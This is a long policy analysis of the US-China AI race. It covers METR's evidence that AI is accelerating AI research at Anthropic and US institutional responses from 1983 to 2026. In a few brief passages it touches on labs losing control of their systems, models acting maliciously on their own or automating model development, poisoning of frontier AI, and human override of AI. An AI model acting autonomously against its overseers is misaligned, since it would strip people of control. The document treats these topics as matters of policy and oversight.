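President Trump said three times in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" or by "a tremendous amount". Nearly everyone else who has estimated the lead has put it in months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed a lead of 6 to 12 months in May 2026. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* collected several earlier estimates. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said three to six months, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would take 6 to 18 months to match each new leading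 American model.

These are judgements, and officials may base theirs on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Some of the speakers also have a stake in the answer. For example, Jensen Huang, who said China was "nanoseconds" behind, runs Nvidia, which wants to sell chips there.

Organisations that test models measure narrower things:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, has put the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about four months. For Chinese models, The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites a broader Epoch estimate of about seven.
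- AISI, the British testing institute, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.
- CAISI, its American counterpart, runs Chinese and American models through the same tests. In September 2025 it found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. A comparison of this kind shows who is ahead on each test, and needs a further step to turn the result into months.

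The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A lag on an average of many tests can be shorter than the lag on the hardest one, and cyber attack is only one skill. Sheehan was counting the time until someone matches a given model, which nobody can know for the newest models until it happens. The figures also come from different dates, and the gap changes over time. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. That fall shows how quickly American companies released new models, but it does not give the lag in months.

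Companies' own claims about their models are less reliable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire reports that Moonshot considers Kimi K3 comparable to the best American models, and contrasts that claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

All of these comparisons are limited because outsiders can usually test only released models. American companies use stronger models internally for months before releasing them. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, as a company trying to catch up has reason to do, the public figures understate the American lead. Together, the estimates support a lead of somewhere between four months and a year. With a doubling time of four months, that is a ratio of between 2 and 8.

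### Why a lead might not last or might not matter

Many critics of the argument accept that the United States is ahead but deny that it can stay there. The follower has an easier job than the leader, because it knows which goals are achievable and can often see how to reach them. It can download open-weight models and read published research. It can also copy a closed model through distillation, which means asking the better model many questions and training another model on the answers. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in this way. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for the closing gap, though the company was arguing for tighter export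 controls at the time.

A developer can distil only a model that it can query, so it cannot overtake the leader by distillation alone. An American company could prevent its best model from being copied this way by keeping it for internal research, but it would lose the income from selling it. The copying argument is therefore strong while companies sell their best models, and weaker in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the decisive models are used inside a guarded laboratory.

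Other critics think that the lead hardly matters even if it lasts, because armed forces gain more from adopting a technology than from inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry, make a country powerful when they spread through its whole economy. He says this takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States rose faster because it had trained enough mechanical engineers to spread machine-based manufacturing across its industries.

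The Cipher Brief applies similar reasoning to the armed forces, calling a lead of a few months effectively meaningless because bringing a new system into service takes years. If an army takes three years to put a model to use, a rival that gets its own model six months later but needs only two years will have it in the field first. The bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at developing them, so his work does not imply that China will win this way.

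The adoption argument is best supported for equipment and organisation. It is weaker for cyber operations, where spies who misused Claude found that a model can be useful within days of its release. The argument also assumes that people have to do the adopting. Aschenbrenner expected "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that an office could use much like a new employee, and such systems would need less reorganisation than electricity did. Nobody has yet shown an armed force adopting them that quickly.

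Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt the fourth premise. In a paper in RAND's collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would face the same obstacles as in a disarming cyberattack, and the defender could add to them with decoys and random movements of its forces. A perfect defence against the surviving missiles would be just as hard to achieve. Fearon accepts that AGI might give one country massive economic and conventional military advantages, but thinks that even that country could not invade China or Russia without risking its own destruction.

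If he is right, a large lead could bring wealth, better intelligence and advantages in smaller wars without being decisive between nuclear powers. His argument is stronger than most in this debate because it doesn't depend on how good the AI is at any particular task, but it assumes that the defender maintains its forces well. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a rival might still turn to sabotage out of mistaken fear.

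Finally, some people reject the premise of the argument. If AGI is a long way off, or if the term is as arbitrary as the CNAS essay holds, there is no single milestone for a country to reach first. *When AI Builds AI*, an account by Toner, Beers and colleagues of an expert workshop on automating AI research, describes a similar division. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

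### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Until late 2026, the public evidence on this question consisted mostly of counts of code written and companies' statements about themselves. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how an eightfold rise in the amount of code written at Anthropic would affect its research output. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, their total output would rise by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8) under a standard economic model. The factor was above 2 in all the models METR tried, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

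METR researchers then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic. The company gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct evidence available on the first two premises. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

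The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its range suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the tests, and that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, which real research often lacks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

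Outsiders cannot check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. His second reason suggests that a rival could gain much of the speed-up by learning how Anthropic achieved it, without stealing any model weights.

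Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number by another route. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

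- Capability comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times the old level.

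Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic shows how much the shortage of computing power already slows researchers down, because ten times the labour yields only twice the progress. By her rule, the labour needed rises with the square of the improvement in methods, so going from a threefold to a sixfold improvement would mean raising labour from 9 times the old level to 36 times.

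Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company estimated that the acceleration was below that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned the other way. Zinner also reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company about to sell shares has reason to advertise rapid progress, but also legal reasons to be careful in such a filing. Outsiders cannot judge the claim without Anthropic's forecasts.

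### The premise that carries the dispute

The first premise, at least in its weaker form, has held up better than many sceptics expected. AI now does a good deal of the work at one leading company and probably speeds it up. The dispute is mostly about the second premise, that the speed-up will compound.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his views strongly towards AI research becoming fully automated soon, but only moderately towards what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The feedback loop has three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. He thinks the METR report is good evidence that the first step is strong. On the second, he argues that a doubling of the pace shows that a shortage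 of computing would not stop progress early, though it might later. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but admitted that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If the acceleration stops at a doubling, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 8. The advocates of adoption then probably have the better case, since a rival could make up for that lead by using its own models well. If the acceleration compounds, the gap could grow faster than any army could adapt, and Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons would become the main reason to think that the leader still could not dictate terms.

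A shortage of computing power would slow the compounding and delay the point at which a lead might become decisive. But the United States has more and better chips than China, as McGuire told PolitiFact, so China would find it harder to catch up in a race that depends on experiments rather than ideas. The American lead would then be smaller than Aschenbrenner imagined, but it might last longer.

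## What US institutions said and did up to the end of 2024

In the early 1980s, US officials already feared losing a race for machine intelligence, then to Japan. The Japanese government had announced a "Fifth Generation" of computers, and the Pentagon responded with its own programme. Over the next forty years, private companies took over the leading research, and officials had to decide what to do about a technology the government no longer paid for.

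### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, proposed in *Strategic Computing* to develop computers that could see, follow speech, plan and reason. DARPA suggested that these computers "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts", and expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

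DARPA made a military case for machines that could adapt on the spot, arguing that existing computers could not cope with surprise. It gave the example of a radar that tracked aircraft automatically in a recent war. Enemy pilots, whose side had the same radar, began approaching in groups of four and splitting up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The computer kept tracking the middle of the group until it had lost all four aircraft. Programmers needed several days to write a fix in their home country and fly it to the radar sites.

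The agency chose an application for each of the main services: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic "associate" for Air Force pilots and battle management software for the Navy, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers would then build what these three projects needed at each level below: vision and speech software, then faster computer designs, then new chips. The scheme's weakness was that an application would fail if any level beneath it failed.

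*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, describes several such failures. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme in ten years. Its expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, never became a general reasoning program that could serve many tasks. The vision software could not reliably interpret scenes from camera data. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate. But the Navy got two useful planning systems, and speech recognition met or beat its targets. By some accounts, one piece of logistics software helped American forces enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI.

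The historians Roland and Shiman put much of the blame on management. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted a broad base of technology, while DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that Congress would pay for. Their successors never reconciled the two aims, and managers tried at least eight ways of running the work. By the end of the decade DARPA had turned from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing. It closed the programme quietly in June 1993, and Congress never asked for an accounting. Roland and Shiman's history has gaps because DARPA, which commissioned it, withdrew its support partway through and never gave them full access to its records.

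Strategic Computing meets three of the five tests of recognition. DARPA said officially that machine intelligence mattered, put its own computing office in charge, and paid for research whose results it could inspect. The programme partly meets the test on planning, because it set milestones for building intelligent machines and handing them to the armed services but gave little thought to what else the government would have to do if the machines worked. It did not need binding powers, because the contractors worked for money. Ample money and a detailed timetable did not produce the technology, which is awkward for later advocates of a crash programme.

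### The 2021 commission and near-term AI

In 2018 Congress created a temporary advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It urged the Pentagon to be ready to use AI throughout its forces by 2025, and the federal government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

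The commissioners concentrated on uses they expected within a few years, such as autonomous weapons, automated cyberattacks, disinformation and faster analysis of intelligence. They also urged the government to state publicly that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They gave AGI only passing attention. That was an ordinary judgement before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but as a result the most thorough official study of AI and security contained almost nothing that later officials could use if progress went faster than expected.

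The commission clearly made an official statement on AI in general, but it did not plan for AGI. It could recommend offices and budgets but not create them, so credit for those belongs to whoever acted on its advice.

### Early controls and the Gladstone study

The Biden administration used binding powers before it had a full strategy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later, Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

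The State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the dangers of AI, and the company published its report in March 2024. According to Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, its team spent a year on the work and consulted about 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and safety organisations, and contacts inside the frontier laboratories, some of whom spoke informally. Such interviews can show what well-placed people fear but not how likely the feared events are, and outsiders cannot check what unnamed employees said.

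The study's main concerns were that thieves would steal advanced systems from poorly guarded laboratories and use them against the United States, and that the laboratories would lose control of their own systems. It compared the possible effect of AGI on world security to the arrival of nuclear weapons. It also assessed its policy options by "AI breakout timelines", meaning the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the best in existence. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough fuel for a bomb. The breakout analogy fits theft less well, because a thief who has a system's weights does not need to train anything.

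Gladstone proposed to act in four stages:

1. Put interim safeguards in place, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
2. Use the time gained to set up basic oversight and train government staff.
3. Pass a law on responsible AI development and create a regulatory agency to enforce it.
4. Extend the same rules to other countries by agreement.

None of these proposals was government policy. The study carried a notice that its views were not those of the State Department or the US government, so its call for a regulator does not count as an official request for binding powers. The State Department deserves some credit for funding the study, but far less than if it had adopted even one of the proposals.

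### The October 2024 memorandum

Executive Order 14110 also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) gives its basic premise, that advances at the frontier of AI "will have significant implications for national security and ...".

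Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. This definition stays current as the technology advances, but it sets no level of ability at which officials should treat a model differently from its predecessors.

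The memorandum's published text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but it tells government testers to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, behave maliciously by itself, or "automate development and deployment of other models" that could do these things. The last item is close to automated AI research, so the memorandum at least took account of the mechanism that might lead from AGI to superintelligence.

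Most of the document consists of tasks for particular agencies, with a deadline for each. The main ones were these:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office | Form a working group on how to buy AI | 23 November 2024 |
| Chief AI officers of 11 agencies | Form a group to coordinate their policies | 8 December 2024 |
| National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office | Review whether spies were paying enough attention to foreign threats to American AI | 22 January 2025 |
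| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of models' usefulness for cyberattack | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| State Department | Write a strategy for international rules on AI | 21 February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI | Try to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
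| Director of National Intelligence's office | List the points where foreign states could disrupt the AI supply chain | 22 April 2025 |

The first two of these deadlines were the only ones in the memorandum that fell before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Nearly all the work he had assigned to agencies would come due under Donald Trump.

Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to model weights or training methods, and he made bringing skilled AI workers to the country a national security priority. But he gave the testers no power over companies. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations. This was the nearest the memorandum came to a contingency plan, and it let the developer decide what to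 do next.

The memorandum therefore meets the criteria for official statements and responsible offices, and partly meets those for money and access. The institute already had agreements, signed in August 2024, that let it test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and by the end of December it and its British counterpart had published results for one model from each company. But the memorandum made all the tasks it assigned subject to available funds and kept outside testing voluntary. Its unclassified text did not plan for AGI, though the classified annex may have. The binding powers were in the export controls and the 2023 order.

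Trump's election put all this in doubt. Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that the new president could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Trump left it in force for more than sixteen months, then rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

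The complaint about suppliers is hard to reconcile with Biden's text, which told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to simplify their contracts so that more companies could compete. Agencies may still have come to rely on one company in practice. Nguyen and Horowitz compare the two documents in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that Trump brought the testing of frontier models inside the security agencies, whereas Biden had sent it mainly through a civilian standards body.

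### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

On 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI so strictly that it was asking for something close to superintelligence.

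The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority, and the funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but offered no specific investment strategy.

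Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, explained the reasoning at a hearing on the report. He said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). This is the strongest form of the argument for a decisive lead, because it treats the advantage as permanent.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, looked for the evidence behind the recommendation and found almost none. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he wrote that, as far as he could tell, neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" appeared anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though it had a detailed section on AI competition with China. The recommendation's wording also did not match the rest of the text. He tentatively concluded that some of the report's authors had inserted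 the recommendation to test public reaction.

Ball then listed questions he thought the commission should have asked, beginning with the military case. The uses the report described, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, did not obviously need huge general-purpose models. A Manhattan Project for AGI would also make little sense if AGI resembled electricity more than the atomic bomb. He also questioned whether a centrally directed race might suit China, which could build power plants and concentrate its chips in one place faster than the United States could.

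Ball also asked who would lead the project, and whether the government would merge the companies and, if so, whose technical approach it would use. He asked whether the many foreign employees of American laboratories could work on the project, and whether the armed forces would release the finished AGI to the public or keep it. The commission had answered none of these questions, though it was proposing what he thought could become a commitment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

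He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and wondered whether giant data centres would be worth building. But models kept improving quickly, although he had allowed for progress by another route, in which a model spends more computing on each answer. His main objection, that the report made no argument for its proposal, does not depend on that forecast. Even if the proposal turns out to be right, members of Congress who read the report had no way to judge whether it was. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, also called the evidence threadbare.

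The recommendation passes two tests, because an official body said that AGI mattered for national security and asked for binding powers in the form of DX ratings. The commission proposed spending but could not provide the money. It gave the Secretary of Defense a part in setting priorities but named nobody to run the project, and it did not say what the government should do with AGI once it had it. Congress is free to ignore the commission's advice and had not created the programme by the end of the year.

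### What officials believed, and what they had done about it

Official documents go through many hands and tend to avoid words such as AGI, so they may understate what the officials who wrote them expected. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, spoke more freely in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He disliked the term AGI but expected extremely capable systems within a few years, quite possibly during Trump's second term. He thought staying ahead of China was essential to American security because such systems could bring military and intelligence advantages. He also said that AI was unusual among revolutionary technologies because the Pentagon had not funded it, so officials understood and controlled it less than they had earlier ones.

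Buchanan said this after leaving office, and a former adviser has reason to present his administration as far-sighted. He could also speak only for himself and the colleagues he worked with, and a belief held by a few people in the White House may never have reached the Pentagon's budget staff. But the October memorandum partly supports him, since it was plainly written with more than the chatbots of the day in mind. It says that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating", and its list of tests includes the automation of AI development.

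His account is more damaging on the government's preparation. When Klein pressed him on what the government would do if AI displaced large numbers of workers, Buchanan had no worked-out plan to describe. The lack of a plan is harder to excuse if senior officials really expected AGI within a few years than if they thought it decades away.

By the end of 2024, the White House had gone furthest. It had declared frontier AI a security matter, told named agencies to test it, obtained early access to some models, and imposed binding chip controls and reporting requirements. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had orders to act, but most of the deadlines were still ahead. Congress had set up two advisory bodies that warned it about AI, but it had passed no law to govern frontier models. The review commission was the only public body to make AGI an explicit goal, and it had no power to pursue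 it. No agency had published a plan for how officials would know that AGI had arrived, who would then take charge and what they would do.

The White House's achievements were also easy to undo, because they rested largely on presidential orders. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which included the instruction to make developers report on their largest models.

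## How Congress and the Pentagon have acted since 2025

In December 2025 Congress passed a law with a section directing some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to prepare for AGI. Because the requirement is in law, it is harder to undo than a presidential order. Over the following year the Pentagon gave as many as 2 million people access to frontier models and blacklisted one of the companies that make them, but it gave no public sign that the officials had started their work on AGI.

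### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

On 31 July 2025, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced S. 2604, a bill to have the Secretary of Defense set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Such bills rarely pass on their own, so sponsors try to add them to the annual defence act, which Congress treats as must-pass. Negotiators from the two chambers put a revised version of Rounds's text into the act for fiscal 2026, the budget year that began in October 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The provision became law on 18 December as Section 1535.

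The committee's members are the same in both texts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-ranking military officer co-chair it. The other members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for buying, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's AI office. The Secretary may add others. These officials control much of what the armed forces buy and how they train, so any policy they agreed on would have a good chance of taking effect.

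The negotiators changed the committee's tasks more, as a comparison of the U.S. Senate bill with *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (US Congress, 2025) shows:

| | S. 2604, as introduced | Section 1535, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
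| Policy on future systems | None required | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Technical guardrails as well, and a study of how people could override the AI |
| Resources | Required resources, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
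| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Deadline to set it up | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |

Both versions also required the committee to study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess how far adversaries were pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against their use of it.

The missing definition could affect how urgent the committee thinks its work is. If the committee defines AGI as a machine better than every expert at everything, it can reasonably conclude that there is plenty of time. Rounds's lower threshold would have made that conclusion harder to reach.

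The other changes shifted the law's emphasis from building AI to controlling it. Rounds had asked how the Pentagon might pay for AGI in unusual ways. A government that wanted to help a company build AGI might well use such methods, including purchase commitments and loan guarantees. Congress replaced that question, and another about partnerships with private firms, with one about how commanders would keep control of AI that their own side had put into its networks.

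### Whether the committee has met

The Pentagon has never announced that the committee exists. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that Hegseth had set it up by the deadline or that it had met. Nothing made public since then settles the question. Congress did not require the Pentagon to report either event, so the committee could be meeting in private.

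At least one senator tried to find out. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March and asked for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days. His letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces in full, contains some of the most detailed questions about AGI that any member of Congress has put to the Pentagon:

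- How large does the Pentagon think the gap is between Chinese and American frontier models, and what would it need to know to measure the gap better?
- Could AI that is good at AI research improve so quickly that one side gains an "enduring AI lead", and how would American spies detect a Chinese attempt?
- How might China sabotage or poison the development of frontier AI in the United States?
- If China trained a model in a secret data centre, would its use of power, cooling or chips give it away?

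Banks was asking the Pentagon to test the premises of the argument for a decisive lead. The US-China Commission had not tested them when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. The Pentagon has not made any answer public.

Even if the committee meets, it may not do much. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. Depending on its first meeting date, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so this kind of committee could still help.

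The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report's deadline. Congress set no tasks for those months, though they would be the natural time to put the findings into practice.

### What else Congress ordered

Most of the AI sections in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act concern models the Pentagon already uses or could buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on AI from DeepSeek and companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for research and some security work. Congress also ordered a policy against tampering with military AI, and isolated computing environments where staff can safely experiment with models.

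The work required by Section 1533 is the closest to that of a testing body. A team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must write one framework for judging the performance and security of every major AI system in the Pentagon. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028, two years after the act became law. If the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would grow 64-fold over those two years.

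The required assessments also leave out some systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues note that the most powerful models may be available to very few people. A cyber weapon built on a frontier model and used by forty people, for example, would not require an assessment.

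Congress and the Pentagon's leaders also disagree about how fast to move. In Section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to set security standards for companies that develop or host its AI, and to weigh the harm from delay against the danger of theft and sabotage. Three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth sent his commanders the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), in which he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its users intend.

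Hegseth set up a team that can waive internal rules to speed up AI development, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said the Pentagon would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Some of those barriers were probably pointless, but officers who expect to be blamed for delay also have a reason to do less testing, which is how an armed force learns that a model fails under pressure.

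### The bill for fiscal 2027

The House and the Senate have each written a defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, after a 14-hour session, and its Senate counterpart followed on 12 June. The main AI provisions are these:

- *House (H.R. 8800).* The Pentagon would have to record and fix failures and security flaws in its AI systems, and would get a procedure for bringing new models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping an attack.
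- *Senate (S. 4784).* The Pentagon could create a separate combatant command for autonomous systems, on a level with the commands that run wars in the Middle East or the Pacific. It would also build a department-wide system for using AI agents, as described in MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Basumallik and colleagues found the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons much more detailed than the House's. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes a Senate clause to stop contractors from training commercial models on government data.

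House members added more provisions on the floor, including a strategy for spreading AI through the armed forces and the defence industry, a report on AI-powered attacks against military bases and staff, and public summaries of the Pentagon's reports on its autonomy policy, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much closer to a plan for AGI. Under the amendment that Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, filed in June, the Pentagon's AI office would:

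1. define levels of AGI by what each would let a country do, for example in cyber attack, weapons research or making better AI;
2. run war games to find out how such systems could cause a crisis or upset existing war plans;
3. write response plans that explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in an emergency;
4. identify any legal powers and staff that it lacked for carrying out the plans;
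5. decide which models would be too dangerous to let an adversary steal, and protect them with methods borrowed from the rules on nuclear secrets;
6. assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build AGI, including its chain of command, size, location and staff.

Harrigan defined AGI more strictly than Rounds had, as expert performance across many fields, including weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement. He also tried to solve the shortage of people who understand the subject by proposing that at least half of the technical staff have graduate training or equivalent experience, and that staff spend periods of 90 days or more at leading AI companies.

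Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from the same state, filed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which called for a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the Pentagon's purchase and use of advanced AI systems. Both amendments were proposals by individual members rather than actions by Congress, and MeriTalk mentions neither among the technology provisions of the bill that the House passed.

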